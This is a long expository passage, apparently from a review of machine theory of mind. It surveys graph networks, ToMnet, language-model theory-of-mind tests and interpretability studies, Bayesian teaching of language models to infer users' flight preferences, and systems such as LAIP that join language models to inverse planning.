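Observers of people rarely have even that much help. In *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018) trained a model to infer relations from movement without labels. Its encoder, a graph network that links everyone to everyone, uses the recorded movements to estimate the probability of each edge type for each pair. Its decoder takes a graph drawn from those probabilities and predicts the movements, using a separate message function for each edge type. A misleading graph usually makes the decoder's predictions worse, and training adjusts both the encoder and the decoder.

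Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)]

Here x stands for the movements, z for the edges, q for the encoder's estimate of the edges and p(z) for a prior over edges. The first term rewards edges from which the decoder can predict the movements well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises estimates far from the prior. The prior can reflect an expectation that most pairs are unrelated. For recordings of a person walking, Kipf and colleagues gave "no edge" a prior probability of 91%.

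The decoder could still predict the next step well while ignoring the edges, because objects barely change course from one moment to the next. Kipf and colleagues prevented this by making it predict ten steps ahead, by which time errors about which objects affect which others have built up.

This is Bayesian inference about a hidden cause, with a neural network trained to make the estimate quickly. Neural relational inference therefore uses all three ingredients of the combination view. But its hidden causes are types of relation, and it has no variables for goals or beliefs.

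Kipf and colleagues checked the inferred edges against the true ones in simulations. Each pair of objects had one of two relations with equal probability, so guessing would score about 50%.

| System | 5 objects | 10 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Particles joined by springs | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| Charged particles | 82.1% | 70.8% |
| Coupled oscillators | 96.0% | 75.7% |

When Kipf and colleagues instead trained the encoder on the true edges, it scored about 95% or more in every case. The movements therefore contained enough information to infer the edges, and the model trained without labels missed some of it.

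They also tested the model on basketball, using 12,000 four-second recordings of the pick and roll, a play in which one attacker blocks a defender to free the teammate with the ball. The nodes were the ball, the two attackers and their two defenders. One learned edge type mostly linked the ball and the player holding it to everyone else, and the other mostly linked the remaining three players to each other. This is a sensible division, but neither type means "teammate" or "opponent". The model also predicted no better than a version that linked every node to every other and inferred no relations.

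A model can even predict movements well while inferring the wrong relations. In *Dynamic Relational Inference in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, Xiao, Singh and Yu (2020) simulated particles connected by springs that vanished and came back. All the models they compared predicted the movements almost perfectly, but they differed sharply in how often they identified the springs correctly. In a separate test with fixed springs, neural relational inference identified the springs correctly 99% of the time when it had to predict 40 steps and 69% when it had to predict only four. Xiao and colleagues suspect that it picks up something like correlation between paths, which is hard to detect in short recordings. This matters for social scenes, because who is talking to whom at a party may change every few seconds.

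### Predicting what other agents will do

Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*, dropped the step of inferring the graph. They linked every object to every agent and the agents to one another, and gave the edges no attributes. The graph network, which also had a memory, had to work out for itself what each edge meant while learning to predict the agents' next actions. The agents were neural networks that had learned to play three games by trial and error:

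- In Cooperative Navigation, two agents on a 6 × 6 grid earn a point each whenever each stands on one of two marked tiles. A game lasts 20 steps.
- In the Coin Game, two agents have 10 steps to collect coins of three colours. Two colours are good and one is bad, but each agent knows only one of the good colours. To find the other, it has to watch which coins its partner picks up. The two share gains and losses.
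- In Stag Hunt, two or four agents move among three stags and 12 apples for 32 steps. An agent can take an apple alone for 5 points. A stag is worth 10, but two agents must step on it together. Unlike the stags in the experiment with human observers, these stand still.

Tacchetti and colleagues recorded 500,000 games for training. They then measured how many steps a model could predict in a new game before it got any agent's action wrong, and averaged the result over 128 games.

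"Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning" compared the Relational Forward Model with five other models. The two without relations were the same network with each node linked only to itself, and an ordinary network with memory that received all the attributes in one long list. The three relational models were neural relational inference, an attention model that reduces each relation to a single number, and a version of the Relational Forward Model without memory.

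All the models did about equally well on Cooperative Navigation, which is easy. The two models without relations did worst overall. The Relational Forward Model beat neural relational inference by a wide margin on the other two games. The only difference between them was that neural relational inference inferred its graph, while the Relational Forward Model started with everything linked. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that inferring a graph is poorly suited to games where the relations that matter only become clear during play. Their model also beat the attention model throughout, and in Stag Hunt even the version without memory beat it. Representing a relation with a message of many numbers therefore seems to help more than using a single weight.

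The model with only self-links is a weak test of social relations, since removing the edges also cut the direct links from apples and stags to the agents. The network given the long list is a fairer comparison because it received all the information, and it still did badly. But all these networks were small, with at most 64 units per layer, so their ranking is poor evidence of how large ones would rank.

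### What the edges reveal

After training, each edge carries a message, which is a list of numbers. Tacchetti and colleagues measured the length of each message (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers) and found that it indicates how strongly the sender affects the receiver. In Stag Hunt, the object with the longest message to an agent was usually the one the agent would move towards or away from next.

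The message from a stag to an agent grew when the stag became available and shrank when the agents caught it. The messages between the two agents also grew when there was a stag to catch, but the appearance of apples, which need no partner, had no clear effect on them. These messages were larger when fewer apples were left, which Tacchetti and colleagues attribute to competition.

The length of a message does not show whether the influence is good or bad. To find out, they trained the model to predict each agent's total reward for the rest of the game, with and without the edge between the agents:

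value of partner = predicted reward with the edge − predicted reward without it

Without the edge, the model has to average over what the partner might be doing. If the prediction is higher with the edge, the partner's actual position and behaviour are helping the agent. The difference between the two predictions was positive around the time the agents caught a stag, as expected.

This is a useful measure of who benefits from whom, and it needs only recordings of behaviour. But it differs from what people usually mean by helping. It would count a partner who stood on the right square by accident as helping, and it could count someone who blocks a friend's path to protect them as a hindrance.

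### Learning to play with a partner

Tacchetti and colleagues also put the module inside agents that were still learning. The module predicted the partners' next moves, and the agent saw these predictions as an extra layer in its image of the game, brightest where a partner was most likely to go. Each learner played alongside fully trained experts. Every player could see the whole game, and the module learned at the same time as the agent, so it gave the agent no new information.

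In Stag Hunt, learners with the module scored above 25 after about 600,000 steps, while those without it needed about a million. With four players, the figures were about 500,000 and a million. In Cooperative Navigation, learners without the module needed twice as many steps to reach the same score. In the Coin Game, learners with the module learned more quickly to tell their partner's good colour from the bad one. The overall gain was smaller in this game, and Tacchetti and colleagues suspect this is because learners without the module already played close to perfectly.

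This is some evidence of functional theory of mind, because the learners used predictions about a partner to act better with that partner. However, the module's benefit was faster learning, and the partners were trained programs in small grid worlds. People vary much more and may change their behaviour when they notice someone anticipating it.

### Attention is message passing

Language models do not use hand-drawn graphs. Their transformers take in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and update each token with a mechanism called attention. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, sets the equations side by side. Token i has a list of numbers hᵢ, and attention computes

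wᵢⱼ = exp(Qhᵢ · Khⱼ) / Σ exp(Qhᵢ · Khⱼ′)

new hᵢ = φ(hᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ · Vhⱼ)

Q, K and V are learned tables of numbers that transform each token's list. The product Qhᵢ · Khⱼ scores how relevant token j is to token i, and the first formula turns the scores into weights that add up to one. With three tokens and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of the update comes from the first token.

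A transformer layer is a graph network in which the tokens are nodes and every token has an edge to every other. The message from j to i is wᵢⱼ · Vhⱼ. The messages to each node are summed, and a small neural network, φ, updates the node. Transformers run several sets of Q, K and V in parallel, so they can track different kinds of relation between the same two tokens. Battaglia and colleagues listed attention as a kind of graph network in 2018.

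The claim that a machine needs relational structure can mean that the network should compute with pairs of entities and apply the same function to every pair, which every transformer already does. It can also mean that the designer should specify which pairs matter. This stronger claim is much harder to defend, because a transformer can learn to give the other pairs very little weight.

There is direct evidence of this from chemistry. Graph networks for molecules usually link only atoms within a fixed distance of one another. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues instead gave a plain transformer the type and coordinates of each atom and trained it to predict energies and forces (*Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, 2025). In the early layers, attention fell with distance roughly as 1/r², as electrostatic forces do, and dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, the range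 that designers usually choose by hand. With a billion parameters, the transformer was about as accurate as a physics-based graph network trained with the same amount of computing. It also learned patterns that would have been difficult to specify in advance, such as wider cutoffs for isolated atoms.

Kreiman and colleagues still supplied the entities, since each atom had its own token. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) makes the general point that transformers replace the problem of designing a graph with that of designing tokens that can represent it. In a written story, the words "Alice" and "Bob" solve much of the problem because they already pick out the people. Square patches of video don't separate people in this way, since one person may cover twenty patches and share some of them with a chair.

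Linking everything to everything can also be an advantage. An ordinary graph network gives two people the same list of numbers if their surroundings look alike. In a ring of six otherwise identical people, each friends with the two next to them, all six get the same list, so a model that compares those lists cannot tell a pair with a mutual friend from a pair on opposite sides of the ring. *Plain Transformers are Surprisingly Powerful Link Predictors* (2026) uses a standard transformer to avoid this weakness when predicting missing links in a network.

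Joshi adds a practical reason for the success of transformers. Current chips are much better at the large matrix multiplications that attention requires than at the scattered look-ups of a sparse graph, so graph networks can take orders of magnitude longer to train. The fact that graph networks are less popular is therefore only weak evidence against choosing a graph by hand, which might still be better on different hardware or with little data.

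### Pedestrians and traffic

The most practical social use of relational networks has been predicting where people will walk and drive. A robot in a crowd or a self-driving car needs to predict that two pedestrians will probably step around each other, or that a driver entering a roundabout may give way. According to the review *Mapping the Urban Mobility Intelligence Frontier* (2025), the Social-LSTM model replaced hand-written rules of interaction with learned ones by pooling information about nearby walkers. Later models learned how much each person affects the others, including the effect of fast walkers who are still far away.

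*Spatio-Temporal Graph Dual-Attention Network for Multi-Agent Prediction and Tracking* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021) represents pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles as nodes and their relations as edges, with separate edges for each direction. The network then uses attention to estimate which neighbours and which past moments matter most.

*Social Graph Mamba* (2026) describes a graph model that avoids computationally intensive attention. On ETH/UCY, a standard set of recordings of walking crowds, the model's predictions had an average error of 0.23 metres along the path and 0.37 metres at its end. It beat most of the other graph models and transformers in the comparison and came second to MART, which represents groups of walkers explicitly.

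That is a point in favour of relational structure, but other results on the same recordings are less clear. *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking* (2026) finds Social-LSTM no more accurate than a similar network that ignores other people. The paper's own model, which sorts social interactions into learned clusters, does much better than earlier models on the ETH recordings and about as well as the best on UCY. Some scores in this comparison count only the best of 20 predicted paths, so a model can score well without identifying the most likely path.

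### What a graph leaves out

A person usually has to decide what the nodes represent. This is easy for basketball players and pedestrians, but a quarrel between two families could be modelled with two nodes, one per family, or twelve, one per person. The right choice may also change as the scene unfolds, for example when a group splits up. Battaglia and colleagues regard this kind of change as an open problem. Connecting every pair of nodes avoids having to choose the edges, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of entities.

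Graphs also suit some kinds of social knowledge better than others. An edge joins two entities, so a relation that involves three, such as Ann's jealousy of Ben's friendship with Cara, has to be built up from several messages or given its own node. Beliefs about beliefs are recursive, and Battaglia and colleagues note that recursion is not straightforward to represent in a graph.

The biggest limitation of these networks is that they can predict movement without explaining it. A large message vector from a stag to an agent shows that the stag matters to the agent, but not whether the agent wants it or has merely noticed that its partner does. SocialGNN also has no variable for anyone's beliefs. A graph network trained on enough scenes of people looking for things where they last saw them could probably predict that Sally will go to the basket. Its messages might contain something that works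 like her false belief, but no part of the network would be labeled as a belief. To find it, researchers would have to search the messages for numbers that change when Sally's belief does and stay the same when only the marble moves.

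## The case for general-purpose learning

Supporters of general-purpose learning argue that people's beliefs, aims and relationships shape what they write and do, so a network that predicts writing or behaviour well enough has to represent those influences in some form. On this view, the network does not need a part designed specifically to represent beliefs.

### Why prediction might be enough

For each word of a text, training imposes a penalty of −log p on a language model, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The best possible predictions average over the situations that could have produced the text:

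p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(next word | z) × p(z | text so far)

Here z is a hidden situation, such as "Alice and Bob are a couple". *Everything Is Prediction*, an article on machine learning as Bayesian inference, gives this formula for language models in a slightly more complex form. The second factor is a posterior, the same quantity that an onlooker at the food truck needs.

Suppose a story says that Alice and Bob bit from the same end of a burrito, then continues "Bob took Alice's", and the next word is "hand". Say "hand" has a probability of 30% if they are a couple and 1% if they are not. A model that uses the bites to estimate a 90% chance that they are a couple gives "hand" a probability of about 27%, for a penalty of 1.3 (the negative natural logarithm of the probability). A model that ignores the bites and estimates a 25% chance gives "hand" about 8%, for a penalty of 2.5.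 Over millions of stories, training favours changes that make the network predict more like the first model.

The formula describes an ideal predictor, so it doesn't prove that a real network tracks z. A network can do well on most stories by using shallower patterns, and training pushes it less to go beyond them as the remaining errors become rare. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, language models only partly pass tests of Bayesian consistency. For instance, changing the order of the examples in a prompt changes their predictions.

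The same reasoning applies to getting to know someone new. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* points out that a Bayesian predictor adapts faster than any other, on average over tasks drawn from its prior. Training one network on a wide variety of tasks should therefore push it towards Bayesian inference, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it.

Supporters can also point to earlier results. Learned models of walking crowds replaced hand-written rules of interaction, and a plain transformer roughly matched a graph network with physics built in. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (Aru and Vicente, 2018) describes how networks that learned to recognise objects from photographs developed a series of processing stages similar to those in the primate brain.

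Aru and Vicente doubted that this success would carry over to theory of mind. Vision systems have a clear training goal, recognising objects, but they saw no comparable goal for understanding minds, because skills such as communicating and deceiving are hard to turn into a score. They also argued that infants learn about people quickly because they are born with a tendency to attend to faces, eyes, hands and speech. They concluded that scaling up the deep learning of the time would most likely not produce human-level theory of mind. They noted that some theories of communication implied that training on huge amounts of text would never produce a system able to communicate meaningfully. That implication now looks wrong, and next-word prediction has turned out to be a more useful training goal for social skills than they expected.

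### ToMnet

The clearest early demonstration on behaviour instead of text came from DeepMind. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to watch an unfamiliar agent briefly and predict what it would do next. Unlike inverse planning, ToMnet started with no planning procedure, no list of rewards and no rule for what an agent could see. It had three parts, which training adjusted together:

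- The **character network** reads recordings of an agent's past behaviour, turns each into a list of numbers and adds the lists up. The total describes what the agent is generally like.
- The **mental-state network** reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, together with the character list, and produces a list describing its present state.
- The **prediction network** takes both lists and the current scene. It predicts the agent's next move, which object the agent will take and which squares it will visit.

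The names of ToMnet's component networks describe the jobs the designers intended, but training rewarded only accurate predictions. Its training included many different agents, so memorising one agent's behaviour was of little use. ToMnet had to become good at learning about new agents from a few recordings, which is an example of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the network's trained connections, which capture what the agents have in common, to a prior, and the lists of numbers it computes for a particular agent to a posterior.

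Their simplest experiment shows why the comparison is apt. Each agent on an 11 × 11 grid chose among five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put) with its own fixed probabilities. A number α sets how evenly the agents in a population spread their choices. If an observer has seen an agent act n times and it did the same thing each time, Bayes' rule says that it will do so again with probability

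(α + n) / (5α + n)

In a population with α = 0.01, nearly every agent has one favourite action, so after a single observation the agent is 96% likely to repeat that action. With α = 3, one observation raises the probability only from 20% to 25%, and five observations of the same action raise it to 40%. A ToMnet trained on one population came close to the exact answer for that population, and one trained on a mixture of the two learned to allow for both kinds of agent.

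In another experiment, agents walked to one of four objects, and a fifth of them were heavily penalized for walking. If an agent had gone out of its way for an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain. According to the naive utility calculus, people reason similarly, but ToMnet was given no information about penalties or rewards.

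### Sally and Anne on a grid

For the false-belief test, Rabinowitz and colleagues used neural-network agents that could see only the 5 × 5 block of squares around them. An agent had to reach a marked square before collecting its favourite object. When it stepped on the square, there was a 10% chance that the objects would instantly change places. If this happened out of its sight, the agent headed back to where it had last seen its favourite, as Sally goes back to her basket. ToMnet saw the whole maze, including the changes the agent missed.

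After training on 40 agents, ToMnet made predictions about 40 new ones. It predicted that an agent would change course if the agent could see the objects move, and would otherwise go back to their old location. ToMnet had therefore learned to separate the state of the maze from what the agent had been able to see, though imperfectly, since it too often predicted that distant changes would affect an agent.

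A ToMnet trained without any episodes in which objects changed places showed the same pattern. It had presumably learned from ordinary episodes that objects outside an agent's view have little effect on what the agent does. Rabinowitz and colleagues stress that the architecture is simple and attribute the result to what an observer can learn by watching competent agents with a limited view.

A later version also predicted where agents believed the objects were, but its training data included the agents' own reports of their beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues accept that this method would probably not scale, because people report their beliefs less freely and nobody can list every belief a person has.

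These experiments show that a network can predict actions based on false beliefs without a hand-written model of planning, at least in a small maze where it can see everything. Aru and Vicente object that ToMnet learned from correct answers, had a complete view of the scene and never acted in it. Their own experiment avoids part of this objection by rewarding a network for finding food near a dominant rival, a set-up copied from research with chimpanzees. The network learned to go for food the rival could not see and avoid food the rival could see, although it still made mistakes.

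ToMnet also had some designed structure, with separate parts for an agent's lasting character and passing state of mind. Versions without these parts predicted less well. ToMnet therefore supports the claim that a machine can learn how agents plan and form beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that a machine needs no designed parts.

### Language models and human samples

Language models have no part designed to represent character or mental states. The most careful early comparison of these models with people is by Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They gave five kinds of test to three models, in 15 separate chats each, and to about 50 people per test. The hinting test checks whether someone understands an indirect request, such as when a friend by a closed window says it is hot. Strange stories involve things like misdirection.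 In a faux pas story, someone says something hurtful without realising it. The table compares each model's results with people's.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | about equal | about equal | about equal |
| Irony | better | worse | worse |
| Hinting | better | no clear difference | worse |
| Strange stories | better | no clear difference | worse |
| Faux pas | worse | worse | better |

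Because most of the tests were already public, the researchers also wrote new stories with the same logic. GPT-4's scores on these did not differ reliably from its scores on the originals, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its performance. The models did badly on some altered false-belief stories, but people also did badly on half of the alterations.

The faux pas results show that scores can be misleading. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. Participants then have to say whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but usually answered that the story did not say whether Lisa knew. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead which was more likely, GPT-4 chose the right answer every time. Its low score came from reluctance to commit to an answer. Further tests suggested that LLaMA2 scored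 highly only because it tended to answer that characters did not know things.

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested longer chains of mental states. A sixth-order statement would be "Ann suspects that Ben hopes that Cara believes that Dev knows that Eve wants Finn to think the shop is shut". They wrote new questions by hand and gave them to five language models and a new sample of adults. GPT-4 matched the adults overall, and Google's Flan-PaLM came close. GPT-4 did better than the adults on sixth-order questions, perhaps partly because such long chains strain human memory, whereas a transformer can attend to every earlier word.

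GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM date from 2023 and 2022, so these results are old. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises more recent work in which six models took five tests of emotional intelligence ten times each and averaged 81%. The human average was 56%, but it came from the studies that originally validated the tests, so people and models were not tested together. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, reports that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but describes them as brittle.

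Once models match people on a test, scoring higher is weak evidence of anything more. Supporters of general-purpose learning therefore also need to show that training has led the network to represent social situations internally.

### Shared components for minds and meaning

People work out what a speaker means partly with the same brain regions they use to reason about minds. Understanding the remark about the hot room, for example, depends on guessing what the friend wants. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models also use shared components for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the interpretation of language in context. A transformer's design doesn't require this, and a model could instead have separate tricks for each kind of test.

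The researchers first tested 48 models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. Larger models did better on both. Models' average scores on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.68. Part of this correlation must reflect general ability, so the researchers checked whether a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its grammar and sentence-comprehension results did. The theory-of-mind score was the better predictor, even after controlling for the size and type of model.

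They then looked inside 20 of the models using a neuroscience method that finds brain regions that respond more to stories about minds than to closely matched stories about something else. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In the matched story, a printed bus timetable is out of date because the departure time has changed. Only the first story is about a belief, as in Zaitchik's photograph test.

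In each model, the researchers selected the units that responded most strongly to the mental part of such stories, up to 1% of all units, and set them to zero. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of units that showed the least difference. Switching off the "mental" units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than the control did.

The effect was small. On the statistical model's scale, theory-of-mind scores dropped by 0.25, only 0.06 more than in the control, and pragmatics scores dropped by 0.30, 0.07 more than in the control. Scores on grammar and sentence comprehension did not clearly fall, but the researchers could not establish that pragmatics was affected more than these general language skills. Switching off the same units also harmed the models' ability to track where objects are, about as much as it harmed their social reasoning. Most of the result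 came from the stories about false beliefs and economic games, while the set about what speakers intend did not have the expected effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

### Where beliefs are stored

Other researchers have searched for representations of particular beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who decoded characters' beliefs from a model's internal activity and showed that changing this activity affected the model's answers. The second result matters more, because a researcher may be able to decode a belief from a network that doesn't use it.

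Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined how a model answers a false-belief story correctly. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, and focused on its attention heads, which move information between tokens. One group of heads in the middle layers detects when a representation, such as Sally's outdated belief about her marble, differs from the current state of the world. A separate group in later layers retrieves the answer, and the two groups together determine what the model answers.

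The comparison tasks included stories about false photographs and problems with no natural language, and the researchers concluded that the detection mechanism is general. It handles a belief like any other record that can be out of date. This fits the idea that training builds general tools and applies them to people, but it also makes a correct answer about Sally weaker evidence of understanding minds in particular. Some children pass the photograph test but fail the belief test, which shows that people can have the first ability without the second.

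Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has computations specific to beliefs. The units in Tsvilodub and Klumpp's study may be candidates, because the researchers chose them for responding more to beliefs than to outdated pictures. But the units also affect object tracking, which is a reason for doubt. Another 2026 study, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, attributes the distinction between belief and reality to how a network routes information, with both using the same slot. If that is right, the network would have no separate store of beliefs.

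### Teaching a language model to update its beliefs

Inferring what somebody wants from their choices is the simplest form of inverse planning, and training on text alone can fail to teach it. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked language models to recommend flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the model picked one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. Flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gave each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and always chose the flight with the highest weighted total. This gives 624 possible users, excluding the one who gives every feature a weight of 0.

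That number is small enough for exact Bayesian inference. The researchers' program, the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all users as equally likely, then rules out those who would not have made the observed choice. Suppose only price and duration matter, so there are 25 possible users, and the user chooses between a short, expensive flight and a long, cheap one. If we score the lower value of each feature as 0 and the higher as 1, someone who takes the short flight must give duration a lower weight than price. That leaves 10 of the 25 users, and the next choice can rule out more.

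The Bayesian Assistant recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of the eight language models hardly improved. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, and the best, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%. People went from 39% to 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the interaction to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. In a later summary, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain that without special training, models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

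Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models further on example conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight that the user preferred. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, it gave the same recommendations as the Bayesian Assistant, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations in the final round. This further training did not include hotels or shopping.

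| Model | Extra training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | right answers | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | right answers | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | right answers | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 68 | 59 | 69 |

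The model learns better from imperfect Bayesian guesses than from correct answers because the guesses depend only on the evidence so far and change with it. In the first round, the correct answer depends on preferences the model has had no chance to observe, so the model can't learn a rule for finding that answer.

The skill transferred well to hotels, which have the same structure as flights, and to a shopping task with real products. In shopping, Bayesian teaching had a smaller advantage over training on right answers, only three points for Qwen. Models trained directly on shopping still did better than any of the models trained on flights.

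The researchers also collected choices from 500 real people. Their preferences were harder to predict than the simulated users' because they did not always choose in line with what they had said they wanted. The models without extra training did well from the first round, probably because many people like cheap flights, but did not improve as they saw more choices. The Bayesian-taught models improved and ended up more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant, whose strict rules work poorly when choices are inconsistent.

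### Whether the trained model is Bayesian inside

A language model can copy a Bayesian program's answers without reasoning like one. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, comparing the Gemma model taught with Bayesian guesses to the one taught with right answers. The Bayesian-taught model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the other model 69%. When the Bayesian-taught model got it wrong, it tended to favour the Assistant's second choice over its last.

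The researchers could decode estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, more accurately in the Bayesian-taught one. They then replaced part of the internal state with one typical of a different preference, such as a liking for low prices. If a model uses its estimate, its recommendation should change whenever the new preference calls for it and otherwise stay the same. The Bayesian-taught model scored 77% on this test. The other scored 52%, close to chance, so it hardly used the information it had about preferences.

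Finally, they took each model's estimates and did the rest of the calculation exactly. This raised the Bayesian-taught model's agreement with the Assistant by only two points, to 86%, but raised the other model's by nine, to 78%. The Bayesian-taught model was therefore already using its estimates almost fully, and its remaining errors came mostly from the estimates themselves. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian-taught model is still not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

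### Why both sides can claim the result

Supporters of general-purpose learning can stress that the finished system is an ordinary language model. The researchers added no component for preferences or probabilities and still trained it to predict the next word. Training on right answers alone, which a company could collect from records of its customers' choices, produced more than half of the improvement on the flight task in all three models. The skill also carried over to shopping, where the range of possible preferences is too large for anyone to write an exact Bayesian model.

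Supporters of the combination view can point out that the models lacked this skill even after training on an enormous amount of text, much of it about people making choices. They learned it best when trained to imitate a probabilistic model that researchers had written by hand. The most successful network was also the one whose internal estimates were closest to those given by Bayes' rule. On simple tasks, Qiu and colleagues got still better results when they used a separate program to turn the model's stated estimates into recommendations.

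The two sides are partly answering different questions. If the combination view means that a finished machine must contain an explicit probabilistic component, Bayesian teaching counts against it. If it means that someone must introduce probabilistic inference at some stage, the experiment supports it, though only for models with seven to nine billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason in words, would benefit from a Bayesian teacher. If such models learned to update their estimates equally well from right answers alone, the hand-written teacher would look like a way to save data and computing power. If the gap remained however large the model, the case that prediction alone is not enough would be much stronger.

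## Systems that join language models to probabilistic models

Bayesian teaching uses a probabilistic program to train a language model, then leaves the program out of the finished system. Several groups have instead built systems that keep a probabilistic model. The language model generates possible explanations of a situation, and the probabilistic model calculates how plausible each one is, given what happened.

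This division of labour addresses a weakness in each method. Inverse planning needs someone to list the possible goals, beliefs and costs for every new scene, and a language model can do that for almost any scene that words can describe. Language models often fail to revise their estimates as evidence comes in, as the flight experiment showed, and a probabilistic model can make these revisions exactly using Bayes' rule.

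In these systems, the language model supplies the hypotheses and a program computes the posterior. Some systems also use the language model to estimate the likelihoods, while others calculate them with a planning program or a simulation.

### Booking a restaurant for a colleague

Suppose Carol has to book a restaurant for a colleague's surprise party. She does not know what the colleague likes, so she watches what she eats. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, put their system, LAIP, in Carol's position, and had another language model play the colleague. LAIP works as follows:

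1. The language model GPT-4o reads about the workplace and writes 20 hypotheses, such as "loves Thai food", "is on a budget" and "prefers simple, home-cooked meals". One of them is that the colleague's favourite food is something completely unexpected.
2. For each scene, GPT-4o lists six things the colleague might do.
3. It estimates how likely each action would be if each hypothesis were true.
4. The colleague acts. Her choice arrives as free text, so a program compares its wording with the six listed actions and gives the most weight to the closest.
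5. Bayes' rule updates the probability of every hypothesis, and the results become the priors for the next scene.

The four scenes were an ordinary lunch at a food court, a working day downtown with many kinds of restaurant nearby, a trip to a small town with only fast food and doughnuts, and a day off when the colleague felt sick and needed something plain. She chose Thai food once. The table shows two of the hypotheses across scenes like these, with invented meals and numbers.

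| Scene | She eats | Likelihood if she loves Thai food | Likelihood if she prefers simple food | Probability that she loves Thai food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 50% |
| Food court | a sandwich | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% |
| Downtown | Thai curry | 0.5 | 0.05 | 87% |
| Small town | a burger | 0.6 | 0.6 | 87% |
| Feeling sick | plain rice | 0.8 | 0.9 | 86% |

The burger doesn't change the estimate of the colleague's tastes, because anyone in that town would have eaten something like it. The rice changes it only a little, because almost anyone who feels sick wants plain food. A system that counted meals would infer from three plain ones and one Thai one that the colleague likes plain food.

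LAIP assigned probabilities of about 19% each to "loves Thai food" and "craves Indian food", both of which were among the colleague's true preferences, and 15% to Mexican food. A baseline that prompted for the probabilities directly gave 25% to "is on a budget", 24% to "prefers simple, home-cooked meals" and only 2% to Thai food. This example is a single story about a simulated colleague, so it illustrates the method but is a weak test of it.

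### How much the arithmetic helps

Gelpí and colleagues ran their main tests on a task modelled on the food trucks. Someone walks past an open Chinese restaurant to look at a Japanese one that he cannot yet see, then comes back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, he probably likes Japanese food best, Chinese second and Mexican least. Out of 20 hypotheses, LAIP with GPT-4o gave this ranking a probability of 48%, while GPT-4o on its own gave it 1%. If the Japanese restaurant was open and he still turned back, that ranking fits his behaviour poorly, and LAIP gave it 0.3%.

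They then tried ten paths with seven language models and compared the answers with an exact Bayesian calculation. The table gives the correlations for five of the models. "One prompt" means the model had to carry out all of LAIP's steps in a single answer.

| Language model | LAIP, program does the arithmetic | LAIP, language model does the arithmetic | One prompt | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
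| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
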